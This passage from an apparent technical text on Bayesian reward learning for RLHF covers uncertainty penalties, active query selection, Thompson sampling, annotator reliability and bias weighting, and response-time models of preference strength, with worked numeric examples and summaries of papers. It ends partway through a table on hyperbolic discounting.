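Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious response 5 points and the other two give it −5, while all ten give a plain response 2 points. The suspicious response has the higher mean, 3, but with c = 5 its adjusted reward is only 0.9, below the plain response's 2. The formula for normal posteriors can be very inaccurate here because the scores form two clusters. With c = 0.5, the formula gives the suspicious response −13, far below any of the ten models' scores, while the exact value is −4.2.

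A learner that maximizes expected reward should use the mean, as the previous section explained, so Bayes' rule does not itself require a penalty for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues even give a Bayesian derivation in which uncertainty raises the reward by s²/(2c). The penalty is an extra precaution, useful because a search for high scores tends to find the reward model's errors.

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty by generating up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Penalising the uncertainty estimated by the Laplace approximation improved the results considerably, and the variance worked about as well as the standard deviation. This supports using the penalty to choose among existing responses, but they did not test it in reinforcement learning.

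### Asking the most informative question

Human answers are expensive, so a learner should ask about the pairs that will teach it most. For a comparison, the expected information gain, which the previous section introduced for demonstrations, is

EIG = h(p̄) − E[h(p)], with h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here p is the probability that the person picks the first response under a given reward function, and p̄ is the average of p over the posterior. The function h measures how unpredictable the person's choice is, in bits.

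In the following example, the learner thinks it equally likely that an annotator cares mainly about accuracy or mainly about brevity.

| First response against second | P(first) if accuracy matters | P(first) if brevity matters | Variance of p | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paraphrases | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate and long, against wrong and short | 90% | 10% | 0.160 | 0.53 |
| Accurate and short, against wrong and long | 99% | 80% | 0.009 | 0.08 |
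| Slightly more accurate, but slightly longer | 60% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.03 |

The learner should ask about the second pair. The answer to the first is hard to predict but would reveal nothing, as with the jail square in the previous section.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use the variance of p as a simpler measure. It usually picks similar questions, though it ranks the last two pairs in the table the wrong way round. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and asked about the pair whose choice probability varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

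With fewer than 20,000 choices, their system matched standard training with 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the models continuously during training instead of collecting all the data first. The forecast that the advantage would reach 1,000-fold at a million choices is an extrapolation. More generally, many methods for choosing questions rely on local approximations of the reward model, and according to Liu and colleagues, researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

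### Thompson sampling

A learner that must perform well while it learns can use Thompson sampling. For each decision, it draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if that function were correct. If the posterior probability that a user wants accuracy rather than brevity is 75%, the learner gives the accurate answer three times out of four and the brief one otherwise. As evidence for the accuracy preference grows, it tries the brief answer less often. To choose two responses for comparison, the learner can draw two reward functions and take the best response under each.

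Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that a Thompson sampling algorithm's total shortfall from optimal behaviour over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore falls to a tenth when the algorithm runs for 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the preference model and that the functions the algorithm considers include the correct one.

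Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, combined Thompson sampling with a Laplace approximation on the final layer, which had about 512 weights. Their method, Bayesian RLHF, picks the first response by Thompson sampling, then picks a second response that is either strong or hard to compare with the first. A setting α controls the balance between the two. Standard training picked both responses at random.

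After 1,400 comparisons, the Bayesian reward model predicted 59.7% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for standard training, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. These results are for the best of five values of α, though all five beat standard training in both experiments. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting did not use uncertainty to choose the rival, so that part of the method did not produce the gain. The experiments used a very small language model, with another reward model as the annotator, and did not measure whether the final language model improved.

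A comparison that is informative about the reward isn't necessarily good for training a language model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of responses in several ways and used them for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Randomly chosen pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.046, compared with 0.016 for pairs with the greatest uncertainty and 0.023 for pairs from two Thompson draws.

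Thompson sampling tended to select two good responses, which left little contrast to learn from. A reversed version pairs the best response under one draw of the reward model with the worst under another, and it raised the score by 0.127. The results depended on the training method, since ordinary Thompson sampling did much better with two alternatives to direct preference optimization. A language model judged all the pairs in place of people.

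### Doubt about the reward, not about the human model

These methods assume the Bradley-Terry model is correct and measure only how unsure the learner is about the reward. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise similar responses in 8,000 out of 10,000 comparisons. With the same prior as before, the Laplace approximation gives length a weight of 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The result is the same whether the annotators value detail or choose long responses without reading them.

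If the people comparing responses don't read them, none of the three uses of the posterior helps. The penalty for uncertainty about length is close to zero, further questions about length seem uninformative, and nearly every Thompson draw gives length about the same positive weight. An ensemble has the same problem, since all its members learn from the same choices with the same loss.

Experiments with simulated annotators can hide errors in the learner's model of human choice. Asghari and colleagues' simulator drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the learner's model was correct by construction. To represent doubt about its model of human choice, a learner needs at least two such models in its posterior, and data for which they make different predictions.

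## How much weight each answer deserves

The standard model uses the same rationality coefficient β for every answer. A learner can instead use a lower β for answers that are likely to be less reliable because of the kind of feedback, the annotator, or a question on which most people make the same mistake.

### What β does in training

With a coefficient β, the Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison becomes ln(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is again the estimated reward gap in favour of the chosen response. Each training step changes d in proportion to the slope of this loss, which has size

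β × (1 − σ(βd)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The factor 1 − σ(βd) is the probability the model gave to the response the person did not choose, so surprising answers get more weight. The table shows the weight for three values of β.

| β | Model already favours the chosen response by 1 | Model is indifferent | Model favours the other response by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
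| 5 | 0.03 | 2.50 | 4.97 |

At β = 0.2, an answer has little influence whatever the model currently estimates, and at β = 0 it has none. At β = 5, an answer that contradicts the model's estimates shifts them strongly, which is a problem if the person answered by mistake.

Lowering β for one answer reduces its influence relative to the others, but lowering it for all answers does not correct a bias they share. Suppose 75% of people pick the biased response in some pair. With unlimited data, the fitted reward gap d in favour of that response satisfies σ(βd) = 0.75, so d = ln 3 / β. This is about 1.1 for β = 1 and 11 for β = 0.1. The gap grows as β falls because a more erratic chooser needs a larger gap to pick the biased response 75% of the time. No positive β reverses the gap's direction.

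The direction of the learned preference can change only if β differs between the two answers. Let β_b be the coefficient for answers that favour the biased response and β_u the coefficient for answers that favour the other. When both responses have equal reward, the biased answers pull with strength 0.75 × β_b / 2 and the others with strength 0.25 × β_u / 2. The loss has a single minimum, so the stronger pull at this point determines which response ends up with the higher reward. The minority's preferred response gets the higher reward only if β_u is more than three times β_b, and there must be some reason to treat the minority's answers as that much more reliable.

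### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In a calibration phase, they told a person which reward function to pursue, collected feedback, and picked the β that made this feedback most probable. Knowing the reward function in advance removes the ambiguity between β and the scale of the reward.

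The simulations used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, and the reward function gave each colour a value. The learner calibrated β on 20 pieces of feedback, then received five more about an unknown reward function and computed the posterior over 1,000 candidates. When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1 implies, the calibrated learner did far better than one that assumed β = 1. When the person was less noisy, calibration made little difference to the resulting policy's performance.

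Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it because it makes the learner give too much weight to mistakes. Suppose one option is better by 2 and the person's true β is 1, so they pick the worse option 12% of the time. If the learner's β is set to 5, it gives that mistake a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward function. If β is set to 0.2, the probability is 40%, so the learner learns slowly but a mistake does little harm. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

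They also state that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. This is not true in general, because a reward function that favours the same choices by wider margins has a higher likelihood. Their proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the noisy-rational formula.

Underestimating β also causes problems, since it can lead the learner to request the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the person was very reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and almost random in demonstrations (β = 0.1). The learner needed the right values of β to choose comparisons.

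Even when β is the same for every kind of feedback, its value affects which kind is most informative. Demonstrations were most informative when the person was highly rational, and comparisons when the person was erratic. An erratic demonstrator often picks one of the many options that reveal little about the reward, whereas the learner can choose a comparison between two informative options. So starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, though common, is not always right.

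A calibrated β also helps with some systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who cared too little about later rewards and gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means acting as well as if the reward were known and 1 means acting at random. The regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a calibrated β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Part of the benefit comes simply from lower confidence, since reducing the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 without calibration also narrowed the gap for short-sighted demonstrators.

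Calibration did not help with optimism, where the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value calibrated on one did not carry over to others. Strongly optimistic behaviour also did not look like noisy-rational behaviour under any of the reward functions.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested calibration on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding unless the person pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, the researchers calibrated β on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner chose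 which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

The study is small, and calibration assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own. The researchers describe calibration as a way to test whether β matters, not as a practical procedure.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Annotators also differ from one another, and Liu and colleagues describe a separate β for each annotator as a common way to model this. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates these βs together with the rewards, without calibration data. If all annotators share one reward function, their choices reveal the ratios between their βs. Suppose one annotator picks A over B 88% of the time and another does so 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first annotator's β is about four times the second's, whatever the reward gap between A and B. If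 they disagree about a new pair, it takes about four answers from the second annotator to cancel one from the first.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give an algorithm for data from many crowdworkers. It alternates between two updates. With the rewards fixed, each worker's coefficient becomes

β = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²), with κ_i = tanh(βd_i/2) / (2βd_i).

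Here d_i is the current reward of the item the worker chose in comparison i minus that of the other item. κ_i is computed from the previous value of β and equals 1/4 when βd_i is zero. The algorithm then holds the coefficients fixed and updates the rewards, giving more influence to workers whose β is further from zero. It also rescales the rewards to a standard size.

Suppose a worker judges ten pairs that each have a reward gap of 1, and agrees with the current ranking seven times. The sum of the d_i is 7 − 3 = 4. Starting from β = 0, the update gives 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8, and repeating it converges to ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A worker who agrees five times gets a β of 0, and one who agrees three times gets −0.85.

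On a dataset of 250,249 judgments about which of two faces is older, this raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%. There was little left to correct because the dataset already excluded workers who failed easy test questions. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of texts, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The benefit was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, some of whom clicked at random, always chose the same side or gave reversed answers. When spammers made up 44% of the workers, the plain Bradley-Terry ranking became much worse, while the new algorithm remained among the best methods.

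Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models. Instead of β, they estimated how often each annotator reports the preference that the model infers from everyone's answers. These estimates averaged 0.646 across the 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset. The lowest were mainly for people who had answered few questions, so those estimates were unstable.

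Huang and colleagues used the scores to decide which response counts as preferred, drop apparent ties, and give more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. A Llama model trained this way won 38.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on one benchmark, after correcting for length, up from 35.6% with standard training. Most of the gain came from relabelling and dropping comparisons. On another benchmark, a Qwen model did slightly worse with this method than with standard training.

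A single β per annotator also can't capture differences in expertise across subjects, since a nurse may be reliable about medicine but not about contract law. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work that lets β depend on both the annotator and the question.

### Reversing a contrary annotator

An annotator who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who always gives the right answer, if the learner knows which is which. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a trust value α that can be negative. The probability that the annotator prefers A to B is σ(α × (r(A) − r(B))), so when α is negative, the learner treats a choice of A as evidence that B is better. During training, α rises for annotators who agree with the current reward estimates and falls for those who contradict them.

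Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Three honest annotators and one contrary one therefore produce the same data as three contrary annotators and one honest one would if the rewards were reversed. The algorithm resolves this ambiguity in favor of the majority. It starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so its first update follows whatever most annotators say. It then increases its trust in those who agree with the majority.

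In simulations with three reliable annotators and one contrary one, the algorithm learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three contrary ones, it learned the wrong direction every time. When it started from large random rewards instead of zero, it learned the right direction in only 36% of runs, even with the reliable majority.

When the majority is reliable, reversal can help a lot. In a simulated robot-arm task with one contrary annotator out of four, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time with reversal, but almost never with a standard method that trusted everyone equally. In a walking task with two reliable annotators out of five, replacing one of the random annotators with a contrary one raised the score after 500 comparisons from 263 to 533. The contrary annotators in these tests were programs that consistently reversed their answers. When a simulated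 annotator reversed its answers only some of the time, its trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive.

Judging annotators by how well they agree with others makes a shared bias worse. Suppose three of four annotators pick longer responses without reading them, and most questions pair a long response with a short one. The learner infers that length is good and gives the careful fourth annotator a low or negative trust value. If the value is negative, that annotator's choices of short responses count as further evidence that longer responses are better. The same can happen to an annotator who has different preferences. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people have legitimately different values, reversing a dissenter's choices could override valid preferences.

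### Scoring each answer for bias

To correct a bias that most people share, a learner needs information from outside the choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get it from a language model used as a judge. Their main example is the Linda problem from psychology. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable, because everyone it describes is also a bank teller.

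The judge sees the question, the possible answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that answer is then

β = σ(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With the values for their main dataset, θ = 0.40 and k = 30, a score of 0.2 gives a β of 0.998, a score of 0.4 gives 0.5, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.002. In practice this is close to deleting every answer that the judge considers biased.

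The score depends on the chosen answer as well as the question. A correct answer to the Linda problem keeps full weight, and it is especially valuable because few people give it. Horter and colleagues tested this on a small dataset, where scoring the chosen answer led to 54.6% correct responses. Scoring only the question led to 9.4%, about the same as making no adjustment. This matches the calculation above, since a score for the question lowers β equally for both answers, so the majority's answer still wins.

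The experiments used two collections of questions with known answers. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct response and a biased one. The training data contained three labels favouring the biased response for every label favouring the correct one, and none of the labels came from human annotators. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Mistral 7B, against it.

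On CogBias, the original Mistral model gave the correct response 42.4% of the time. Training with any fixed β from 0.1 to 1, or with a randomly chosen β, reduced the rate to about 1.8%. Training with the judge's scores raised the rate to 67.6%. The next table shows how the result depends on the share of biased labels.

| Correct to biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set from the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
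| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also improved a Qwen model's score from 45.8% to 60.0%. It did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On BRU, the adjusted model gave the correct response 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for fixed β. It scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the original model, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not statistically significant.

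### How good the judge has to be

The judge for CogBias, a small Mistral model, identified the more biased response in 82.2% of pairs, with some help. For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 examples with known answers to check whether the judge tended to get the direction wrong, and reversed its scores if it did. They also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k.

Training with the judge's scores improved on the fixed-β baseline by over 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate. The average of 67.6% therefore mostly combines biases the model learned to avoid with others it still almost always shows.

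A rough calculation explains this pattern. Suppose the judge either keeps or deletes each label, and is right about a share p of the questions. With three biased labels for every correct one, the remaining correct labels have a total weight of p and the remaining biased labels have 3(1 − p), so the correct labels outweigh the biased ones only if p is above 75%. With five biased labels for every correct one, p has to be above 83%.

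Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak judges. They added random errors to the scores until the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, and found that correct adjustments to β were still larger on average than incorrect ones. But they did not train any models on these noisier scores, and their measure does not count how many adjustments were incorrect.

Stronger judges may solve much of this problem for well-known biases. GPT-5.2, the judge for BRU, identified the biased response in 98% of pairs. But these were textbook biases with a clear right answer, and it is harder to say whether someone who prefers a longer or more polite response has made a mistake.

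The method is also not a human model in the Bayesian sense. Suppose the correct response is better by 1. If the person picks it, β is 1 and the formula gives that choice a probability of 73%. If the person picks the biased response, β is 0 and the formula gives that choice 50%. These add up to 123% because β depends on which response the person picks. The formula is useful for weighting data, but a learner that uses it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule won't get a valid posterior. A proper likelihood would have to include how often people follow the bias, as in the earlier example of annotators who pick the longer response half the time without reading.

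### The paternalism objection

If a judge can delete the majority's answers, it can replace what people want with its own opinion. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer a cautious answer for good reasons, and the judge wrongly classifies their preference as a bias. The method would then train the model to give the answer most annotators rejected. Nobody can detect the error from the choices alone, because they may fit both a bias and a genuine preference, as a later section explains.

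Horter and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They ask what it means to recover a person's true preference when it is not the one the person expressed, and acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people who are short of time, but a language model does not need them. Passing these shortcuts on to a model could also do harm, since users may accept its answers without much questioning.

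The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the right answer follows from the rules of probability and most people would probably accept the correction once they saw why. It is weaker for questions of taste or value, where no experiment can establish a right answer. The restriction to well-studied situations comes from the choice of datasets, and the formula itself lets the judge give a high bias score to an ordinary preference it disagrees with.

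A less paternalistic approach is to check whether each person's answers are consistent, so that no outside judge has to decide which answer is right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes asking annotators the same question at different times, in different words and with the options in a different order, then giving less weight to annotators whose answers change. But this only detects biases that make people inconsistent, so someone who gives the same wrong answer to the Linda problem every time would keep full weight.

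## What response times add

The human models so far use only which option a person chose. Annotation software can also record how long the person took, at almost no cost. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so the time is evidence of how strongly they prefer the option they chose.

### The drift-diffusion model

The standard account of choices and their timing is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It describes a choice between A and B as a running tally of evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. On average the tally changes by v per second, where the drift v is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Random noise with a variance of 1 per second also moves it up and down. The person picks A if the tally first reaches a boundary at a, and B if it first reaches −a. A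 cautious person has a higher boundary and so waits for more evidence. The model implies

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)),

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)). If the options are equally good, the mean time is a².

The choice probability follows from comparing a drift of v with a drift of −v. A path that ends at height x is exp(2vx) times as likely with drift v as with drift −v, however long it takes. At x = a, where the person picks A, this ratio is exp(2av). By symmetry, someone with drift −v picks A as often as someone with drift v picks B, so the odds of A against B with drift v are also exp(2av). This is the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality coefficient β of 2a. A learner that ignores response times is therefore using the standard model, with β measuring how much evidence the person waits for.

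With a = 1 and v = 0.5, the person picks A 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average. With v = 2, they pick A 98% of the time and take 0.48 seconds.

### From times to preference strength

The choices and times together give a simple formula for the drift:

1. Let c be 1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B. The tally at the moment of decision is then ac.
2. The noise averages out to zero, so the mean tally at that moment is v times the mean time.
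3. Therefore a × mean(c) = v × mean(t), and so mean(c) / mean(t) = v/a.

In the two cases above, the mean of c is 0.46 and 0.96. Dividing each mean by the mean response time for that case gives 0.5 and 2, which are the correct drifts.

Response times also help separate β from the reward, which choices alone cannot do. Someone with a = 1 and v = 1 picks A 88% of the time, and so does someone with a = 2 and v = 0.5. But the first person takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05 seconds. This method assumes that the noise is equally strong for everyone. If it isn't, the learner can measure each person's rewards only relative to that person's noise.

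Even a single timed answer gives a posterior for the drift v. The likelihood of v is proportional to exp(acv − v²t/2), so if a is known and all drifts are equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is normal with mean ac/t and variance 1/t. With a = 1, the probability that B is better is 8% if the person chooses A after half a second and 24% if they take two seconds.

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. The table shows the Fisher information about v in one answer, which is how much the answer adds to the precision (inverse variance) of a good estimate of v. When the choice and its response time are both observed, this information equals the mean response time in seconds.

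| Drift v (a = 1) | P(A) | Information in the choice alone | Information in the choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.001 | 0.25 |

When people nearly always pick A, it is hard to tell a strong preference from a very strong one by their choices alone, but the mean response time in the last row is still half that in the row above.

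### Tests on snacks and gambles

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to a bandit problem, in which a learner has limited time to find a person's favourite option by asking questions. For each pair of options, the learner divides the sum of the choices by the sum of the response times. It then uses linear regression to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options.

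Tests on three datasets compared a learner that used response times with one that used only choices. In the datasets, 42, 31 and 39 people chose between snacks or between gambles with food as the prize. The learner that used response times identified the favourite option more reliably in all three. However, the answers came from drift-diffusion models fitted to each person, not from the people themselves, so the tests show how much response times help if the model is right.

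Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used the real answers from the 42 people who chose between gambles. They trained GPT-2 to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, then tested it on people left out of the training data. With 16 earlier choices, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. In a simulation, response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for unfamiliar kinds of people, but lowered it slightly for familiar kinds, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

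### Training reward models with times

Annotators usually judge each pair of responses only once, so a reward model has no mean time per pair to divide by. A developer can train a second network to predict the mean time, but its errors then distort the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem with the loss

(c − (t − t̂) × r̂ − r × t̂)².

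Here a is 1, t̂ is the predicted mean time, r̂ is a rough estimate of the reward gap from choices alone, and r is the improved estimate that training adjusts. If r̂ is exactly right, errors in t̂ cancel out. If r̂ and t̂ are both 10% too high, r is off by about 1%, compared with 9% without the middle term.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of choice-only learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. In a simulation with 2,000 pairs and a = 0.9, the mean squared error was 16.2 with choices alone, 11.2 with response times but no correction, and 9.3 with the correction. When the learner used its estimates to pick options, it lost 0.36 in reward with choices alone and 0.30 with response times, with or without the correction.

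Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the times. Their method groups comparisons that should have similar timing, such as those from one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the estimated reward gaps in favour of the chosen responses, in that order, the probability of the ranking is

Π exp(d_j) / (1 + Σ exp(d_i)),

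where the sum covers comparison j and all slower ones. With one comparison in a group, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With two comparisons whose gaps are 2 and 0.5, the probability is 46% if the faster answer has the larger gap and 14% if the slower one does. Training therefore assigns larger gaps to faster answers without assuming any formula for the times.

In simulations with 50 comparisons from five groups that worked at different speeds, ResponseRank raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7% when the answers came from a drift-diffusion model, and from 76.9% to 80.8% when the response times were less noisy. Ranking the drift-diffusion answers across all groups instead of within each group gave 69.9%, which was worse than ignoring response times.

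### Annotators with different preferences

Training data usually pool answers from many anonymous annotators who may want different things. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer A (v = 0.5), 30% strongly prefer B (v = −2), and a = 1 for everyone. The average drift is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, so B is better on average. But annotators choose A in 52% of comparisons, because a choice counts the same however strong the preference behind it. They would also choose A 52% of the time if everyone had v = 0.03. If each annotator answers only once, no number of choices can distinguish these two cases.

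Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't help, because that formula assumes a single drift. In this example it gives 0.04, still in favour of A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead convert each answer separately and then take the average:

estimated average drift = (1/n) × Σ c_i w(t_i).

The weight of an answer given after time t is

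w(t) = Σ (s_k²/t − 1) exp(−s_k²/2t) / Σ (−1)^k s_k exp(−s_k²/2t),

where s_k = (2k + 1)a and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With a = 1, answers after 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds have weights of 3.0, 1.0, 0.16 and 0.004. Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weight function for which the average of c × w(t) equals v, whatever v is. The estimate is therefore right on average for any mixture of people, and in the example its expected value is −0.25.

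The learner must also estimate a, the distance to the boundary. For a large number λ, the average of exp(−λt) depends almost entirely on the fastest answers, whose speed depends mainly on a. As λ and the amount of data grow at suitable rates, −ln(average) / √(2λ) approaches a. To handle many different questions, Echenique and colleagues regress the converted answers c × w(t) on the differences in features between the options.

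The method does not require a record of who gave which answer, but it does require that choices follow the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary and noise for everyone, that extreme drifts be rare, and that people's preferences be unrelated to which questions they receive. The average drift is a fair measure of what a group wants only if equal drifts mean that people care equally.

In simulations, the new estimate's error kept falling as the data grew, while the Bradley-Terry estimate's error leveled off. Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared estimates from pooled answers with the average of the participants' individual estimates. With 5,000 answers, the cosine similarity was about 0.998 when the pooled estimate used response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 when it used only choices.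 Response times helped, but pooling did little harm in this dataset even without them.

### Other reasons for slow answers

People may also respond slowly because the texts are long or because they are distracted or careful. If a learner treats these delays as signs of a weak preference, it will infer the wrong reward.

The simplest way to account for reading time is to subtract a constant from every response time. For the snacks and gambles, the fitted constants averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, and Li and colleagues found that ignoring them made little difference. But responses from a language model can take minutes to read, and some take much longer than others. Echenique and colleagues suggest adding length as another feature that affects the drift. This does not fully solve the problem, because a term added to the drift makes one response more likely to be chosen, whereas a long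 text can slow the decision without favouring either response.

A distraction makes a strong preference look weak. With the weights above, if an annotator would have answered in 0.5 seconds but is interrupted for 1.5 seconds, the weight of the answer falls from 1.0 to 0.004. The learner loses evidence but does not infer the opposite preference. ResponseRank limits the damage from very long pauses because a pause can at most move a comparison to the bottom of its group.

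Careful annotators have higher boundaries. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries differ, their simplest boundary estimate approaches the lowest one. A learner that assumes a boundary of 1 gives almost no weight to an answer that took three seconds, but an annotator with a boundary of 2 and a drift of 0.5 takes about that long on average. Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate boundary for each identifiable group, such as each type of task. Annotators also differ in reliability, and grouping by task does not correct for that.

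These precautions were not enough in the one test on real comparisons of language model responses. Kaufmann and colleagues applied ResponseRank to the MultiPref dataset from the previous section and found that its response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. They suspect this is because annotators also had to rate each response on several criteria and justify their choice, which lengthened the recorded times. The method can work on text with a better signal. When they instead ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. The reward model also matched standard training with about 30% fewer comparisons.

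Fast answers can be more misleading than slow ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that some answers do not reflect any preference, and the speed of such an answer is not evidence of preference strength. An annotator who picks the longer response without reading it will usually answer quickly. With the weights above, a click after a quarter of a second counts about 19 times as much as a choice after one second. If many annotators take this shortcut, a learner that uses response times will overestimate how much people value length by more than one that uses only choices.

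## Modelling biased planning and valuation

A lower β describes a person who makes more random mistakes, but not someone who reliably does one thing while wanting another, such as a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A noisy-rational learner would predict the smoker's behaviour well and infer that they want to smoke. If researchers know what kind of bias to expect, they can include it in the likelihood and infer it together with the reward.

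### Hyperbolic discounting

One well-studied bias concerns delay. Earlier sections used exponential discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts γ^d times as much as an immediate one. Under hyperbolic discounting, it counts

1 / (1 + kd)

times as much, where a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because one extra day always reduces the value by the same factor, γ.

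Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added this discount to the noisy-rational model. In their model, the value of taking action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is the reward and E averages over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β EU(s, a, 0)).

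The value depends on what the person expects to do next, and people can be wrong about that. A naive person expects to keep today's priorities, so they predict a′ using a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated person knows they will be just as impatient later, so they predict a′ using a delay of 0.

### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice and Beth, who walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another one step later, so a donut can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, the café is worth 10 on arrival, and k = 1. The table shows what each option is worth to each woman, ignoring noise.

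| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
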